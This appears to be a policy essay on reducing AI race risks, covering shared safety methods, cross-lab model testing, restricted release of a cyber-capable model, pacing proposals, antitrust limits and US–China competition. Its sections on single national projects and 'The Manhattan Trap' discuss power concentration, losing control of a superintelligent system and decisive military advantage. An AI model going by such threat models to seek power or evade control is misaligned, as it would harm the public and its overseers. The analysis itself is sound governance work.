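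The deal works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three, the leader will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. This pattern also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without being given anything, and if they are worth too much, no deal is possible at any gap.

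A leader can sometimes get a laggard to stop racing by sharing discoveries when offering cash would fail. If the leader pays cash, it keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. Some deals hold even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research, for instance when the breakthrough is probably far off.

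Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of these countries could have built a bomb within a decade, which gave the United States and the Soviet Union a reason to offer the exchange. The treaty's results are hard to judge. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

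The leader would do better to give away a safety method and bargain with useful technology that is not very dangerous. While it holds the method back to get better terms, it remains exposed to the laggard's accidents. Such a deal would be harder for companies than for the two countries in the model, because there are more than two companies, their discoveries are harder to count, and an agreement between competitors to stop research might break competition law.

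### Testing each other's models

Companies can help each other with safety without handing over their methods. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a rival's model, so its finding about o3 is more credible than most companies' claims about themselves. But customers were already using all these models, so the tests came too late to delay their release.

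The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, offers a more regular way to share safety information. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, but the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what members must report or what happens if they don't. The nuclear industry's INPO is also secretive, but it inspects its members, and there is no public sign that the Forum does anything similar.

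### A model for 200 organisations

Sharing is hardest in cybersecurity, because the same knowledge helps defenders and attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the first outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

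Several of these partners compete with Anthropic, but repairing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who uses it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 serious flaws had been found by early June. By then, checking, reporting and repairing flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic also offered other trusted security teams, on request, the bug-finding tools it had built for its partners.

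Some obvious candidates for defensive access to Mythos had to wait. The American cyber-defence agency CISA had no access in April, although the National Security Agency (NSA) did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) reports that European companies had none in early May and that officials complained of having to judge the danger from rumours. The White House also sought to limit access, objecting to an expansion on grounds of security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

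Rivalry may have helped widen access. OpenAI offered the European Commission its new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to share Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic then agreed to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* credits pressure from finance ministers, the European Central Bank and the Commission, so OpenAI's offer may have mattered little. By then, the withholding of Mythos had encouraged the bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral to start work on a European alternative.

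On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, for a total of about 200. It expects hundreds of thousands to need such tools. Anthropic said it could not release the model generally without safeguards that stop attackers but not defenders, and that, as far as it knew, no developer had them yet. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so restricting access could only be a temporary measure. CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group had gained access to the model without permission.

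OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Announcing a danger without describing it

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affected any system in use. Publication also let others check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone with the code for an attack like the one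 on HAWK can run it and see whether it recovers the keys.

The companies were much more secretive in December, when the weaknesses were in cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not reveal the vulnerable algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer "post-quantum" standards rely on different mathematics without these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

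They could keep the attack secret while publicising the remedy, because anyone can adopt the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones. McNaughton did something similar when he explained the idea of a lock on nuclear weapons without revealing a design. But the public cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets.

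The secret may not last. If two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third probably can too, and everyone now knows from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, much as everyone knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Keeping the secret for a while is useful only if banks, governments and other organisations use the time to change their systems.

### A rule of thumb

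A company that is deciding whether to share something can ask who would become safer by having it and who would become more dangerous. The answer depends on the kind of knowledge:

| What | With whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and warning signs | Everyone, without details that help attackers | As soon as the company understands them |
| Safety tests, and methods that do not raise capability | Everyone | As soon as they work, and before a government considers requiring them |
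| Safety methods that also raise capability | Other careful developers, under an agreement | After an independent expert has tried to separate the two |
| Flaws that attackers could use | Whoever can repair them | At once, and everyone else after the repair |
| Advances in capability | Governments and independent evaluators | Before release, with wider publication once the leader no longer needs the lead for safety work |

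The main weakness is that a company would classify its own knowledge. It could call almost any method dangerous to publish, and Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. An independent body could decide instead, but it would need access to the companies' secrets and enough experts to judge them.

Whoever chooses the trusted recipients may also leave out people who need the knowledge, as CISA and the Europeans found. "After the repair" is vague when thousands of organisations have to replace their cryptography, since some will take years. Keeping advances in capability private helps only if the leader is careful, because a reckless leader could follow the same rule and use the time to get further ahead.

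Rivals are also free to ignore a shared method. If two of the four rivals in the opening example did so, the chance of a catastrophe would be 24%, compared with 36% under secrecy and 10% if everyone used the method.

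## One AI project, several, or an agreed slower pace

People who think the AI race is dangerous have proposed three ways to reduce the danger. The developers could combine into one project, so that no rivals remain. They could keep competing under rules that penalize carelessness. Or they could all advance more slowly, by agreement or by law. In September 2026 the heads of four leading American AI companies backed a slower pace, but American law makes it risky for competitors to agree on one.

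### Joining the leader

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety work.

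The idea has some support in theory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that doesn't mind who wins takes every precaution. But the charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and careful enough and has the right values, and a company will rarely think so of a rival it has competed with for years. The promise has also become much harder to keep, because investors now put money into OpenAI expecting it to win. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2018, but by September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

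A government could organise the merger instead. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Its plan was to give the leading companies large contracts, which would not necessarily merge them. Other writers have imagined a single state project that absorbs them all.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international version, in which one laboratory run by many countries would build the most advanced AI and a worldwide ban would stop anyone else from building it. Writers often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre. The comparison is too favourable, because CERN publishes its results and has no power to close other physics laboratories. The ban would also raise the Baruch Plan's problem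 of who takes the first risk.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar, Davidson and MacAskill, 2024), from the research group Forethought, considers how a single national AI project would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between American companies, but it might intensify the race with China, whose government could see a single state project as a bid for dominance. Pooling staff and chips should lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy and the lack of a domestic competitor could shorten it. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research. By that rough estimate, three equal companies that pooled their chips would do research about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone. A careful project could use that advantage to make time for safety work, but one created to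 beat China would be under pressure to use it to move faster.

It is similarly unclear whether a single project would be more secure than several. It has fewer buildings and employees to protect, and intelligence agencies could help. But it is also a much more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder. A government can also demand military-grade security from several companies without merging them.

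Hadshar and colleagues worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no domestic rival and could be far ahead of everyone outside it. Seizing power is hard partly because soldiers, officials and analysts can refuse to cooperate. If the project's AI could do their work, the few people controlling it would need much less cooperation from anyone else. Several projects would give other companies, customers and branches of government access to AI of similar strength. Hadshar and colleagues tentatively oppose a merger largely for this reason, though they think improving whichever arrangement emerges is more useful than campaigning for one.

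This argument holds only if the projects stay roughly level. If one company automated its research first and pulled far ahead of the others, the result would be a single private project.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the usual assumptions behind a state project but argues that they count against it. The assumptions are that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. If so, the paper argues, a country that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finished. A country in a hurry would also be more likely to lose control of its own system. A government that won would hold enough power to override the democratic institutions it had set out to defend.

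Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspection and early warning can therefore change the outcome. This is a good argument against a race for total victory. It is weaker if AI's advantages come gradually, though in that case there is also less reason to start a crash programme. China was developing AI quickly in 2026 without an American state project to provoke it, so starting one may provoke China less than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

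### Competing under rules

Rules could leave the competitors in place but change what they gain by being careless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law of this kind. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

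Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the evaluators are the weak point. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator earning a fifth as much as the people at the next desk to eventually apply to join them. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

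The objection is strong against a voluntary scheme, which is all that existed in 2026, but weaker against the law that Amodei proposes. Such a law could fund the evaluators through a levy on the companies, paid out by a public body, and require a cooling-off period before evaluators join a company they have inspected. INPO's inspections of nuclear plants also needed a regulator's backing.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. He and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but insufficient. One gap is that no company could pay for the largest disasters.

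*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes that courts charge extra, punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been enormous. Suppose one kind of carelessness leads to 100 minor accidents for every disaster that costs $1 trillion. No court could collect the trillion, but if each minor accident cost the company $10 billion, it would pay for the whole risk in advance. The proposal is meant for cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage. A judge would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, which is very hard. American courts also seldom allow punitive damages of more than nine times the actual loss. The proposal would probably need a new law.

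None of this limits speed. A company could pass its audits, carry insurance and still be racing.

### From a July statement to a November delay

The campaign for a slower pace became public in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

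On Saturday 12 September the company heads went further (times are US Eastern, from Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

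Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, means that companies keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe and to let outsiders confirm this. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because, he says, the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could have learned little from them about how to prevent such behaviour.

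President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Shares in AI companies fell. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, judged that the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others would too. In Martin's view, the market reaction gave them another reason not to slow down.

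The government responded on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more independent and persistent.

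The accord now has some deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The accord therefore provides for supervised competition and does not limit the pace of AI development.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic did this to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays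 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

### Six weeks or three days

In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's research continues during the postponement.

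A second measure does more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days for every company. These are the medians from the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland describes as highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
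|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model, so its figures are not independent evidence. It estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to each new AI model, but each wait loses less than 14 days because the company keeps working with its old one. Suppose, as a simplification, that each new AI model doubles the speed of research. During each wait, the company does work that the new model would have finished in seven days, so it loses seven days. After five models, it has lost 35 days.

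Some critics find this far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is measuring how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals and Lifland is measuring how much later the danger arrives. A company that slows down alone gives up a lot for a small public benefit, which is roughly what Gan's model predicts and is the main argument for a rule that binds everyone.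 The pause may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights harder to steal. Announcing a delay also gives rivals a chance to respond, and pacing depends on such responses in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### When a safety agreement breaks the law

If companies gain so little by slowing down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds almost automatically, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much each agreement harms competition against how much it helps. A promise by rivals to hold back a better product looks a lot like a limit on output, and anyone it injures can sue for three times their losses.

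Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who thought it dangerous in a particular trade should ask Congress to change the law.

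Suspicion of safety agreements has some basis in history. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing not to compete over devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had shared their patents free of charge, but the department alleged that they had also agreed on when to install the devices, which would have kept any one company from putting pressure on the others by installing them first. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Sharing a safety technology speeds its adoption only if each company remains free to use it early.

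The law therefore treats some forms of cooperation very differently from others. The ratings below follow from these general principles, which courts have not yet fully applied to AI.

| What competitors agree to do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and accidents | Low | Nobody sells less as a result |
| Carry out safety research together | Low | A 1984 law protects registered joint research from triple damages |
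| Use a common safety test | Moderate | Members could design the test to exclude a rival |
| Wait a fixed time before releasing a model | High | Customers get a better product later |
| Limit the computing power used for training | High | It resembles a limit on output |

This is why Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company may delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and competitors may jointly ask for a law. If the government then limits the pace of development, the companies can comply without making any agreement with each other.

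Nine days after the heads of the companies endorsed pacing, the Associated Press reported an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now known. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) summarises the claim that the four coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Public statements in favour of the same idea are weak evidence of an agreement, and companies may lawfully behave alike if each decides for itself. But the case shows that even talking about a slowdown can expose companies to lawsuits.

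Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, at least for a time, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration criticised that request, according to a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse, but they accept that safety talks should take place and propose a structure for them.

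Antitrust specialists are nearly as unenthusiastic. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the experts the business lobby chose to survey opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One suggested that the Justice Department answer promptly when companies use an existing procedure to ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Another thought it dangerous to let agencies trade competition against safety at all, because advocates of other political goals would soon demand the same treatment.

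Justice Department guidance would be enough for shared tests and warnings, but probably not for a limit on training, because customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve and supervise voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Government supervision would partly address the worry about secret deals, but such an agreement needs an administration that wants a slowdown.

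### Does a brake protect the leaders?

On 12 September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Rules can protect established companies because smaller companies have to spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance. If audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $20 million spends all of it. A limit on the speed of development also helps whichever company is ahead, because it keeps everyone near their current positions. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in September 2026, and that it wants the government to require tests it already carries out. He thinks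 Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares in the company.

However, a rule can exempt small developers by applying only above a certain level of computing power or capability, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and injured people to remain free to sue, which a company seeking protection would not normally ask for. A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be right, as SawStop's probably was. AI companies that want a rule could also first give away whatever others would need to comply with it, such as their tests and safeguards, which is a step SawStop did not take with its own technology.

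Government control over releases can also hurt a leading company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's order of the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

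Anthropic did not control that system, so the simplest version of the capture argument fails, but a subtler version remains. A company with other products and billions in the bank can survive 19 days without its best models, while the same interruption might put a start-up with only one model out of business. An official who can switch off a product without published criteria can also reward friends and punish critics, which gives every company a reason to please the government. This is a milder form of the concentration of power that Hadshar and colleagues fear from a single project. Amodei himself asks in his outline for a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland expects such disputes anyway, because the science of measuring these risks is so poor, but would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

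### How long a lead allows

If American companies want to stay ahead of China, they can slow down together only by as much as their lead allows. Amodei accepts this limit. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even using all of it for safety would give the companies at most a year, which is the minimum he hopes for.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to combine talks with continued controls on exports to China. These controls may preserve the lead that makes a slower pace possible, but they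 also give China a reason to see an agreed slowdown as a way of holding it back.

In Beijing's first response, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", after Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. The United States and China have nevertheless taken one modest step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei credits the White House with setting up. It resembles the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while their arms race continued.

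Open-weight models set another limit. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and remove its safeguards. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw a model because Anthropic controlled the computers it ran on, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the frontier, so American companies that keep a dangerous ability off the market may gain only those months to prepare for it.

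A limit on training would be harder to escape. It would reduce the risk of accidents at the companies it covers, even if open-weight models exist elsewhere. Followers who learn from the leaders' models and papers might also slow down when the leaders do, though nobody knows by how much. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which governments can find and count far more easily than copies of a file. Inspectors would still have to work out what the chips were being used for, and each improvement in efficiency would let a smaller, less conspicuous site do the same training.
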